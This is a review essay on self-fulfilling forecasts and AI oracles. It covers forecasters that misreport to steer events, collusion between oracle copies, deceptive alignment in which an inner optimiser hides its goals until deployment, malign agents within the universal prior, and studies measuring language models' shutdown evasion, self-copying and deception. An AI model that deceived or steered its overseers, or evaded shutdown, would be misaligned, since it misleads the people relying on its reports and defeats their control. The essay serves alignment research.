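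| 25% | 25% | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 70% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Only a forecast of 25% is still correct after people have read it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and here it solves p = 0.1 + 0.6p. But a forecast of 0% has the lowest expected error, because the two terms add up to 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p^2, which increases from p = 0 to p = 1.

A forecaster that maximises its score will therefore announce that a shortage is impossible while believing there is a 10% chance of one. The forecast is dishonest, and it also steers the town, because an honest forecast would have left the chance of a shortage at 25%.

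The town benefits, but only by luck, because the forecaster's score has no term for what people want. If the event were a ceasefire, and each army prepared for peace only when it expected peace, the same formula could apply. The forecaster would then cut the chance of a ceasefire from 25% to 10%.

### Updating and optimising

Suppose the newspaper's forecaster refits its forecast to the frequencies it has observed. It publishes 50% for many weeks, finds that shortages occurred in 40% of them, and switches to 40%. Shortages then occur in 34% of weeks, and after it switches to 34%, they occur in 30.4%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 25%, so the forecasts converge there.

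The forecasts also converge from below. A forecaster that starts at 0% moves to 10%, then 16%, then 19.6%. Each forecast is closer than the last to the probability that results from it, but the expected error rises from 0.10 to 0.138 to 0.159 and approaches 0.1875. An optimiser that started at 0% would stay there, because moving would raise its expected error.

Both forecasters use squared error, but only the optimiser counts the effect of its forecast p on the observed frequency q. The refitting forecaster takes q as given, so the slope of its error is 2 × (p − q), which is zero at the fixed point of 25%. The optimiser's slope is 0.4 − 0.4p, or 0.3 at the fixed point, so it can reduce its expected error by about 0.003 by forecasting 24% instead of 25%. The same distinction between fit and effect separated Emily's two sets of beliefs about the children in the garden.

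The refitting forecaster still influences the town, since its forecast of 25% leads some people to fill their tanks. But it doesn't pick the forecast for that influence, so it fails the second condition for instrumental subgoals.

The training method partly determines whether a developer gets a fixed point or the steering forecast. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under suitable conditions, adjusting a model step by step to reduce its error on each observed outcome pushes it towards fixed points. A method that tries many forecasts and keeps the one that scores best will find the steering forecast instead, and so will an outer search that compares whole learning algorithms by their total scores.

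*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) adds that a model could start steering without any such method. It might have learned to search for high-scoring forecasts. Or, if it was trained only on historical data, where steering was impossible, it might behave differently once people read its forecasts.

Refitting can also fail, because the model may never settle on a forecast. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. A certain type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get the care and 20% of them die. If it then refits to 20%, they lose the care and 90% die. No forecast matches the death rate it leads to, so the refitting model swings back and forth. A model that chose its forecasts to minimise expected error would predict exactly 70%, the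 highest forecast that doesn't trigger extra care. 90% of these patients would then die, and the expected error would be 0.13, the lowest available.

### How often honesty loses

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the fuel example is typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule, they can construct a case that has exactly one fixed point but where another forecast scores better. They also considered worlds whose reactions vary smoothly with the forecast and are drawn at random from a broad class. In such worlds, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that rule out some outcome.

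An honest forecast can be optimal only if changing it slightly would make the event neither more nor less predictable. With squared error and two outcomes, that would take a coincidence: either the change has no effect on the event, or the honest forecast is exactly 50%, where the unpredictability curve is flat.

This matters even when readers react weakly. If the chance of a shortage were 0.2 + 0.2p, the fixed point would still be 25%, but the best-scoring forecast would be about 16.7%, which would make the true chance about 23.3%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the forecast and the true chance. For squared error with two outcomes, the gap is at most the strength of the influence (here 0.2) times the forecast's distance from 50%. That limit is 6.7 percentage points in this case, and the forecaster misreports by the full amount.

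*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows which way forecasts err in a family of cases that includes the fuel example. When a forecast moves the probability of an event towards the forecast, proper scoring rules reward forecasts that are too low if the fixed point is below 50%, and too high if it is above. If extreme forecasts instead move the probability back towards 50%, as when a party's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain, the direction of the error reverses.

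To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds with five possible outcomes and searched for the best-scoring forecast in each. They gave up on 52 worlds where the search took too long. In the other 948, the average distance between the forecast and the probabilities that followed it was 0.100, which is about the distance produced by moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. This distance was above 0.138 in a quarter of the worlds and below 0.042 in another quarter. The average distance between the forecast and the fixed point was 0.152.

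Errors tended to be larger where the honest forecast was far from an even split between the outcomes. This correlation (0.41) was somewhat stronger than the one between error size and how strongly the world reacted to the forecast (0.31). But the worlds were random, so these results show what a score-maximising forecaster would do with that much influence, not how much influence real forecasters have.

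When there are only two outcomes and designers know the greatest influence a forecast could have, they can choose a proper scoring rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. However, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every such rule, the penalty for a given error must vary enormously with the forecast. They compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth.

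### Whether people follow AI forecasts

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) provides some evidence that AI predictions can change what people do. Its experiments are based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle in which a predictor has already guessed what someone will choose, and the payoff depends on the guess. In the fourth experiment, 201 participants faced the same choice five times. After each round, they learned the AI's prediction, their own choice and their winnings.

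The AI followed a fixed policy that nobody had explained to the participants, and it never learned from their choices, but their behaviour still came to depend on which policy it followed. Its predictions became more accurate because people adapted to them, so an observer might have concluded that the AI understood people well.

Borrowers who know how a bank predicts defaults may rearrange their finances to look safer, an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. In medicine, the danger is that a model learns from outcomes it helped to cause. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect this kind of influence. It also reports an earlier finding that a model people rely on too heavily raises more false alarms if it later trains on cases it made predictions about.

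The predictor in the experiment had no goals and couldn't have exploited its influence, so the study supports only the part of the fuel example where readers react to the forecast. Whether a forecaster takes advantage of those reactions depends on how developers build and train it.

### More than one honest forecast

In the fuel example, honesty at least picks out a single forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. A forecast of p makes the chance of a run

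p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)

The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper prints it. The bank will probably survive at 10% and probably fail at 90%, but the expected squared error is 0.09 in both cases, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The 60% forecast has an expected squared error of 0.24. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a fixed point that lies between others, as 60% does, never has the best score under any strictly proper scoring rule.

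If a forecaster refits to past frequencies, its final forecast depends on its first one. From 59% it drifts down to 10%, and from 61% it drifts up to 90%, so the bank's future could depend on a rounding error in the first forecast. An optimiser that isn't required to be honest is worse, because it forecasts a run with certainty. That forecast makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected error of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast.

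Fixed points can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* shows that forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that statistically match the outcomes they influence. But some predictions in its examples match the outcomes perfectly while explaining none of the differences between cases.

Byrnes's example of a system that stands up because it expected to has the same structure. In his exchange with Demski, he denied that learning from errors favours whichever future is easier to predict. He is right about the refitting forecaster, which reaches 10% or 90% without comparing them, but a forecaster that maximises its score does compare the two.

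He suggested that the preference that breaks such a tie could come from something like the brain system that evaluates expectations as good or bad and so determines which ones people act on. He thought the same solution should work whether the forecasts influence another part of the machine or the humans who read them.

Demski wanted people to make the important choices, with the system telling them when there were several forecasts that would each come true if the system made it. Rubi and Johannes explain in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* why leaving the choice to the system is unattractive. An oracle that picks the better future has to know what is good for humanity, and people proposed oracles partly to avoid having to teach an AI that.

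Demski's suggestion is hard to apply in practice to the bank. If a newspaper printed "10%, 60% and 90% would all be correct", depositors would react to the report, and nobody has calculated how. The system would have to tell a small group, such as the central bank, before telling the public. That group would then choose whether the bank survives, which seems better than having the outcome depend on a rounding error.

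### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed removing the influence from the score. They assumed the worst about the oracle: that it is arbitrarily intelligent, wants as much reward as possible, and could talk its way out of confinement if the right person read the right answer. Their "counterfactual oracle" works like this:

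1. Someone asks a question, and the oracle produces an answer.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs. Nobody sees the answer, an automated system waits for the outcome, and the oracle gets a reward based on a proper scoring rule.
3. Otherwise the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer.

The oracle can be rewarded only if nobody reads its answer, so it does best by predicting what will happen then. Say the chance of a fuel shortage is 15% in weeks when the newspaper prints no forecast. The oracle's expected error after an erasure is (p − 0.15)^2 + 0.1275. The second term no longer depends on p, so the oracle answers 15%. Announcing 0% would still calm the town, but it wouldn't increase the oracle's reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of causes and effects,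 in which no path leads from the actual world to the oracle's reward.

In most weeks people do read the answer, and a forecast of 15% makes the chance 19%. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this gap between forecast and outcome in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero for unread predictions but not for published ones.

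People want this inaccuracy in warnings. If a counterfactual oracle were asked about the intensive care patients, it would predict that 90% will die, because that is what happens when no prediction reaches the hospital. The hospital would then give them extra care, and the prediction would turn out false. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about future risks in general, where the best prediction leads people to prevent what it describes. The paper also describes a version in which erasures happen only inside the system's own planning model. Real answers would not have to be hidden, but people would have to trust the model.

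The design needs an automated judge that the oracle can't manipulate, and questions that the judge can settle. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, somebody has to test the treatment after an erasure, or there will be no result to check the oracle's answer against.

The design also requires that people not ask again after an erasure. If one oracle's answer is erased and the newspaper puts the question to a second oracle, the first will predict a world in which people read the second's answer. Rubi and Johannes expect users to do this, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They also describe two companies that each run a counterfactual oracle and ask about the same thing. Each oracle forecasts a world in which nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. If either answer would affect the town in the same way, each oracle answers 0.1 plus 0.6 times the other's forecast.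 These answers are consistent only if both are 25%, which is the fixed point the design was meant to avoid. In the case of the bank, the two oracles could settle on 90%.

### Scoring one answer at a time

Another proposal is to make the forecaster myopic by scoring each forecast only on its own accuracy. This removes a reason to seek influence, which is that more influence could make later forecasts more accurate. Suppose readers came to trust the newspaper more, so that each percentage point of change in its forecast moved the chance of a shortage by 0.9 points instead of 0.6, with the fixed point still at 25%. A forecast of 0% would then make the chance 2.5%, and the expected error would fall from 0.10 to 0.025.

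A forecaster that minimised its total error over many weeks could therefore benefit from building a reputation. If ten weeks of honest forecasts won that extra trust, they would add 0.875 to its total error compared with steering from the start, and it would recover the loss within twelve weeks. Influence is an instrumental subgoal for this forecaster, even though its only final goal is accuracy and it can only publish numbers. Rubi and Johannes add that it might also use its answers to make future questions easier or fewer. A myopic forecaster has no reason to build a reputation or influence future questions.

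But myopia doesn't make the forecaster honest. The forecaster that announces 0% in the original example already optimizes for only a single week. It meets the first three of the four conditions for instrumental subgoals but not the fourth, so it steers what happens in the town without a reason to survive until the following week.

Rubi and Johannes think myopia is quite likely necessary for a safe oracle and possibly close to sufficient, depending on how dangerous self-fulfilling forecasts turn out to be. They think ordinary training on historical data may well produce myopia, but they know of no way to guarantee it. They also describe how a myopic oracle could still cooperate with copies of itself that are answering other questions. If it treats its own choice as evidence about what the copies will choose, it might give a slightly worse answer now because that makes it likely that the copies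 are helping it in the same way.

They make a similar guess about honesty. A model trained on historical data could learn either to report its probabilities or to maximise its expected score, since both give the same answers when forecasts have no influence on the outcome. Reporting takes less calculation, so they see some reason to expect it. If there were fixed points at 80% and 30%, a model that maximised its score would choose 80%, because the event is more predictable there, while one that reported its probabilities would have no preference.

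Armstrong and O'Rourke combined myopia with a short list of permitted answers that the designers believe are safe. An oracle that can only say yes or no is unlikely to persuade anyone to release it. But the restriction does little to prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, because a forecast like "no shortage" would be on any list. They recommend asking questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. They also warn against splitting a long answer between several oracles, because parts that are safe separately may be dangerous together.

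### Taking predictability out of the score

The forecaster gains by steering the event because its score depends partly on how unpredictable the event is. Boeken and colleagues propose subtracting that part and scoring only the gap between the forecast and the event's probability once the forecast has been made. In the fuel example, a forecast of 0% would then have an expected penalty of 0.01 and the honest forecast of 25% would have a penalty of zero, so the honest forecast would score better.

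The penalty is hard to calculate because a single outcome doesn't show how likely it was. Boeken and colleagues give a formula that estimates the penalty without bias from at least two outcomes that follow the same forecast. A newspaper could collect these over many similar weeks, but a forecaster of wars or elections usually gets only one. The method also requires that a fixed point exists, and if there are several, each has a penalty of zero. It would remove the reason to announce that a bank run is certain, but it wouldn't favor either of two fixed points at 10% and 90%.

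Chan considered fining forecasters for dishonesty. If the expected fine in the fuel example is 0.8 times the squared distance from 25%, the best forecast is still 0%. Raising the multiplier to 3.2 moves the best forecast to 20%, and raising it to 15.2 moves it to 24%. Keeping the fine but paying the forecaster a fixed fee regardless of accuracy would produce complete honesty. But the auditor must already have some idea of the right answer, and Chan doubts that anyone knows how to fine an algorithm.

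Conditional forecasts deal more directly with a forecast's influence on the outcome. The intensive care unit can ask what percentage of patients will die with extra care and what percentage without it, instead of just asking how many will die. The honest answers, 20% and 90%, stay correct whatever the hospital does after reading them. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works in general if the forecasts affect the outcome only through the action named in the question.

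However, the forecaster can now influence the decision by lying about the action it wants people to avoid. If it answers honestly, the hospital gives extra care and the expected error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that 95% of patients will die with extra care, the hospital withholds that care and the expected error is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Nobody discovers the lie, because no patient receives the extra care. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can fully prevent this when a single forecaster advises a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best.

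Hudson's solution is to use two or more forecasters and grade each one by how much it beats the others. They all face the same event, so its unpredictability cancels out, and none of them can gain by making it more predictable.

Suppose one forecaster falsely claims that 95% of patients will die with extra care, the other truthfully says 20%, and the hospital believes the more favourable forecast for each action. The patients get the care. The liar's expected error is (0.95 − 0.2)^2 + 0.16, or about 0.72, against 0.16 for the honest forecaster, so the liar loses by about 0.56. If both lie, the patients go without care and neither forecaster wins. But either one could then win by about 0.56 by telling the truth, so the pair of lies is unstable.

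Competition also helps with the fuel forecast, even though that forecast isn't conditional. Suppose two newspapers publish forecasts and readers react to the average. If one honestlyforecasts 25% and the other dishonestly forecasts 0%, the chance of a shortage becomes 17.5%. The dishonest newspaper's expected error is 0.175, lower than the 0.1875 it would get by being honest, but it loses the competition because its rival's expected error falls further, to 0.15.

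Hudson proved that under this kind of zero-sum scoring rule, when every forecaster knows the true probabilities, honest reporting is stable and every stable set of reports leads the decision maker to the best action. No other scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike achieves this. Hudson concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

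The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. If a diner asks only about restaurants, the forecaster can still influence which dish she orders. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search even a very long list efficiently by repeatedly comparing one half with the other.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes, where a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user usually chose the action that looked best according to the forecasts. Hudson deliberately trained the models to account for how their forecasts affected that choice, so they had an incentive to steer it.

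Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the user took, because they learned to push the user towards predictable ones. Their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user stopped getting better results. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy improved on both measures and the user's results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Removing the incentive to steer reduced steering, but making two slightly different versions of the same model compete reduced it faster and further. Hudson suspects that small disagreements help because the more accurate version gains if the user takes the action the two versions disagree about.

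The two competitors in these experiments came from a single model, which avoids training a second one but might let them collude. They can't both gain within the game, since one's win is the other's loss, but they could still have a reason to cooperate if they cared about something outside it, such as which questions people will ask next. Zero-sum scoring therefore works best on forecasters that are already myopic.

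## Predictors produced by training, including language models

Training, rather than a programmer, produces the rule that a large neural network uses to make predictions. Developers choose a measure of error, called the loss, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, to reduce it. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates which small changes to the parameters would lower the loss and then makes them.

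*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) warns against confusing what people optimise a system to do with what the system itself pursues. A network, like the pocket calculator, can be accurate without pursuing accuracy, so we need to know both what the training rewards and what, if anything, the trained network pursues.

### Records that can't change and records that can

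Suppose a network learns to predict traffic from ten years of records. During training it might predict a jam on some Monday in 2019, but its prediction can't affect what happened that Monday. The loss is the average error over the records, so the network can lower it only by matching the records better.

This changes if drivers see the predictions and the developers keep training on new records, because the network has now influenced the data. How the developers use that data determines what the training rewards. They might treat each new record as fixed and move the prediction towards it, like the newspaper forecaster that refitted to past frequencies. Or they might run ten networks in ten cities and keep the one with the lowest error, which favours any network whose predictions happened to make its city's traffic easier to predict.

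### Krueger's experiments

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated the difference on problems small enough to check by hand. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers each round. Both are zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the first number adds an error of about 0.25 but removes the second number's average error of 1, so the total is about 1.25.

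Ordinary gradient descent almost never produced this trick. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the error in the current round, where predicting more than 0.5 increases the error. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to predict more than 0.5 had lower errors, so the outer loop copied them. In large populations the learners often ended up using the trick, although nobody had changed the loss.

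Their other test was a game that each learner plays against its own past self. Defecting raises the learner's score by 0.5 in the current round but lowers it by 1 in the next. A learner that always defects therefore scores −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates scores 0. The learners were supposed to consider only the current round, so they should have defected. They did under the basic training method, but with an outer loop they often cooperated.

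This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it tends to be receiving the benefit of that earlier cooperation when the learners are compared. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, sometimes had the same problem without any outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. Setting a learner to count only the present reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will behave myopically.

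Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy, which moves the learners between copies of the environment after each round. The benefit of a learner's sacrifice then goes to whichever learner comes next, so the outer loop no longer favours making sacrifices. In both tests, this returned the learners to nearly their original behaviour. The main exception was small populations with very frequent comparisons, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

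They also simulated a news site. A small network predicted which type of article each visitor would click on, and the site put that type at the top. Seeing an article made that type of visitor more interested in its topic, and visitors who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The audience therefore changed under any training method, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type of visitor remained.

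In 20 runs with an outer loop, the predictions became accurate sooner, but the audience changed faster and people's interests changed more. Once accuracy passed 60%, networks trained with the outer loop had changed their audience more than equally accurate networks trained without it. Below 60%, they had changed the audience less, perhaps because weak predictors can't exploit their influence. Context swapping did not work well here.

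These experiments are six years old and used tiny networks. Later work, such as Oesterheld and colleagues' results on training methods and fixed points, has supplied much of the theory. The experiments' practical lesson still applies, because a company can create an outer loop without programming one. If it tests several versions of a predictor on live users and keeps the most accurate, it selects partly for influence, however it trained each version.

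### Optimisers inside the network

Training can also produce an inner optimiser, like the trader that manipulated Demski's market. Hubinger and colleagues (2019) describe an inner optimiser as a trained network that itself searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it.

That objective can differ from the training objective. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people pursue other things, and many choose not to have children. Similarly, an agent trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red might learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find its way to the chair.

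Hubinger and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. An inner optimiser might represent the training objective but have a different one, and perform well during training only because that helps it achieve its own objective later. Its objective would have to concern the future, and it would need a good deal of information about its own situation.

### Would a good predictor look for outside help?

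In 2022 an AI safety researcher argued in an online post that even training on fixed records might produce a predictor that seizes outside resources. A very general predictor makes internal choices, such as which inputs to attend to, which computations to prioritise and when to stop, and training shapes these choices to improve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack the computer it runs on and take more processing power, those habits would naturally extend to doing so. The researcher considered this the right default assumption until we know better, though not a necessary consequence.

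The main objection in the comments was that gradient descent would remove such a tendency. Suppose a language model gives the correct next word a probability of 80%. Its loss on that word, the negative logarithm of the probability, is 0.22. If it moves half of that probability to another word to influence its readers, the loss rises to 0.92. Since the training text is fixed, the change doesn't make any later word easier to predict. Gradient descent therefore weakens whatever part of the network made the change.

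The researcher replied that a clever inner optimiser would not make the change during training. Before it was clever enough to steer, it would just predict well. Once it was, it would also be clever enough to wait until deployment. Its training loss would match an honest model's, so gradient descent would have nothing to correct.

The commenter answered that the same is true of a model that predicts well in training and then displays a picture of a paperclip forever. Perfect training scores are compatible with almost any later behaviour, so we need a reason to expect scheming in particular. Gradient descent would also have to pass through imperfect schemers before it reached a successful one, and the imperfect ones would sometimes mistake training for deployment and reveal their scheming. A model that doesn't plan to influence the world is also simpler than one that plans to and hides it.

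The strength of this answer depends on the size of the penalty. A model that halves the probability of the correct word in one training example out of a thousand raises its average loss by about 0.0007, a small difference, but one that gradient descent can act on if it keeps recurring. If the model does this in only one example out of a million, the penalty is a thousand times smaller. If it steers only in response to a sign that never appears in its training data, there is no penalty at all. The objection is therefore strong against a tendency to steer that develops gradually, but weak against one that is already fully developed.

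It also covers only steering through predictions. Taking over another computer would improve predictions, so the loss wouldn't penalize it. But a network in ordinary training outputs probabilities and has no way to get another computer, so training doesn't reward taking one over either. The 2022 argument holds only if the network has learned something as broad as "use whatever helps" rather than a set of routines for directing its own attention. Nobody has shown that it would, and the route planner that considered only the roads on its map shows that a flexible search can stay within narrow limits.

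The two also disagreed about predictors that keep learning after deployment. The commenter argued that such training compares the model with others on the same data, so a model that made the world easier to predict would also make it easier for its rivals and gain no advantage. The researcher objected that a model could instead make events so random that no rival could beat it, as if it turned every question into a fair coin toss and then answered 50%. The commenter replied that training would not lead to this, because at each step the model would gain by predicting the remaining patterns better, and nothing would reward it for adding more noise.

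In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) share some of the original worry. They think any competent predictor has to manage its own time and attention, and that such a predictor might come to treat the rest of the world as another "internal cognitive resource". They doubt that experimenters could recognise one that did from its behaviour, at least without deceiving it about its situation.

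They are still more hopeful about prediction than about other training goals, because prediction is a simple goal. Once a network has a good model of the world, it needs very little extra machinery to aim at predicting the next word. "Satisfy human preferences" takes much more to specify, which leaves more room for a network to learn some simpler goal and only act as if it had the intended one. Text prediction also rewards only the prediction of the current word, and for a long time a network can do it well without knowing that it is a network.

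A network that predicts what people write must be able to represent long-term planning, because people plan. The network could later use this ability to pursue its own goals, especially if developers train it further with rewards.

### Agents among the hypotheses

An exact Bayesian updater is not trained, so training cannot produce a schemer in it, but one of its hypotheses might be a schemer. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument about the universal prior, which gives a k-bit program a weight of about 2^−k and serves as AIXI's initial beliefs.

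The argument has four steps:

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in some of those universes.
2. Those beings could work out that predictors elsewhere use the universal prior, and that the output of their own universe counts as one of its hypotheses.
3. They could arrange for some easily located stream of data in their universe to match everything a particular predictor has observed.
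4. Once their program has enough weight, they could change the stream at an important moment, and so change what the predictor's users believe and do.

The honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and also the location of the predictor's sensor, which takes extra bits. The beings could choose a location that takes very few bits to specify. Suppose the honest program takes 1,000 bits and theirs takes 990. Theirs would then start with 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight. Bayes' rule keeps that ratio the same as long as both programs predict the same observations, so when the beings' program deviated, the predictor's output would follow it almost entirely.

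This would defeat the plan to make AIXI safe by removing the part that chooses actions. The beings inside the remaining system's hypotheses would still rank things by their consequences, even though the system itself would not. Demski's trader is a smaller example of the same problem.

One reply is that a false prediction soon counts against the program that made it. The predictor's total extra loss, compared with knowing the honest program from the start, can never exceed that program's length, here 1,000 bits. This is a strong guarantee for someone who makes millions of ordinary predictions, but it is less reassuring if a single answer could lead someone to build a dangerous machine.

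Critics can also question whether the beings' program is shorter than the honest one. The beings would have to pick out our predictor from all the others they might want to influence, and specifying that choice adds bits to their program. No program can calculate the length of the shortest program for every possible output, so it is hard to see how anyone could settle the comparison.

The most important reply for engineering is that real predictors have limited computing power. A network that does a fixed amount of computation for each word can't simulate the evolution of life in another universe. A prior that also penalised long running times would give very little weight to programs that run such simulations. The original argument therefore applies more to an ideal reasoner than to any machine we could build.

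A weaker version of the problem doesn't depend on other universes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that any search through a space rich enough to contain agents may find one, and that this agent would have reason to appear to share the searcher's aim. Such an agent would again be an inner optimiser.

The 2023 paper by Hubinger and colleagues describes a problem that could affect trained networks. A predictor has to model where its data come from. If it considers every possible source, it may assign some probability to its inputs being simulated, and the simulator it hypothesizes could then influence its predictions. A predictor that considers only physical sources, such as web pages from certain years, avoids this. Hubinger and colleagues expect that the only way to tell which kind a network is will be to inspect its internals.

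### A model and the characters it writes

A language model begins as a predictor of text. It reads the start of a document and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Hubinger and colleagues compare its training text to footage from a camera pointed at the world. To predict that text well, the model has to learn a lot about the world and about how people collect text from it. A prompt serves as evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing.

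A language model can write the words of an agent without being one. Suppose it has to continue a story in which an engineer is about to switch off an AI, and the AI resists in 30% of such stories. A well-calibrated model will write a continuation with resistance about 30% of the time. It would predict a king's response to a rebellion in the same way, even though it has no stake in the outcome. On what researchers call the simulator view, a language model can simulate many different characters without sharing any of their goals.

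*Using predictors in corrigible systems*, an essay about AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, explains that a goal beyond the current prediction would distort a model's probabilities. In the story example, a model with the goal of promoting AI survival might write resistance 40% of the time instead of 30%. Developers could measure this bias on real documents they had kept out of training. It would be much harder to find in new stories, where nobody knows the right frequency, and the test fails completely when each of several possible predictions would come true if the model made it.

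Another online essay, *FAQ*, uses the term "goal agnostic" for systems that have no preferences about the outside world until an input supplies some. According to the essay, this alone doesn't make a system safe. For example, a machine might do nothing when a switch is in one position and try to cause as much harm as possible when it is in the other. The machine as a whole has no fixed preference, but it is dangerous. The definition therefore also requires that a random sample of the system's behaviour should almost never be a dangerous agent. A language model is supposed to meet this requirement because its prompt is like a switch with an enormous number of positions, very few of them harmful.

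That is reassuring about accidents but not about misuse, because people don't choose prompts at random. It also doesn't help much if a computer carries out whatever the model writes, because a model that accurately predicts a ruthless hacker's next command then does the same damage as the hacker. The essay accepts this but argues that a goal-agnostic system becomes dangerous only if someone directs it that way, whereas a powerful optimiser with a badly chosen goal is dangerous from the start.

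Hubinger and colleagues describe how a user could accidentally get a language model to predict the output of a harmful AI. Suppose the user asks for the text of a brilliant scientific paper from the future. The model may infer that an AI probably wrote it, since AI systems may be the best scientists by then. The model then has to predict what that AI would write. If it predicts that some future AI systems will have harmful goals, the paper it produces may contain anything such a system would have hidden in it. Hubinger and colleagues recommend prompts that make a human author much more likely.

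### What base models do when the character is an AI

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Among today's large networks, base models are the closest thing to belief-only systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested where these models' apparent goals come from. They trained four base models with 6.9 billion parameters each and varied only the training text about AI.

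Each test question described a situation, told the model that it was an AI assistant, and offered two actions. The bad option was one that would help with many different goals, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. For one group of questions, Tice and colleagues had written training documents about similar situations. For the other group they had written none. The models chose the bad option this often:

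| Training text about AI | Questions with related documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models had the same training objective, and none had received a reward for staying switched on. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. This is good evidence that the base models were predicting how an AI assistant in their training text would behave. If the choices came from a drive that every good predictor develops, the fall from 45% to 9% would be hard to explain.

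The result is only partly reassuring, because the model trained on ordinary web text still chose badly almost half the time. If someone connected that model to real controls, its predictions about AI would determine how the system behaved. The test also used multiple-choice questions and fairly small models, so it doesn't show how a more capable model would act over a long task.

### What further training changes

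Companies rarely deploy a base model without further training. They usually train it to imitate good answers, then to prefer better answers over worse ones, and then train it with reinforcement learning. One form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards answers that people rate highly. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model is still a predictor, one that predicts text that would earn a high rating. Alternatively, the training might leave only the planning machinery that the model used to predict a helpful person, which would make the model an agent.

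Further training seems to move models away from prediction. According to *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's probabilities became less accurate on a standard test after this training. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their further-trained versions in almost every case. Neither result shows that the trained models have goals, since a model can become a worse predictor for many reasons.

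The evidence on self-preservation is mixed. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. That finding is based on questionnaire answers given by models that are now several generations old.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed a newer model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. Its reinforcement learning based rewards on checks that a program can make, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. The researchers gave 16 saved versions of the model the same 76 tasks, which tested for behaviors such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. Another AI model judged the answers.

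After the model had learned to imitate good answers, 25% of its responses (19 of 76 tasks) showed such behaviour or reasoning. Training on preferred answers raised the rate to 38% (29 tasks). The rate peaked at 46% (35 tasks) early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 12% (9 tasks) in the final version. A larger model with 32 billion parameters started at 36% and ended at 22%.

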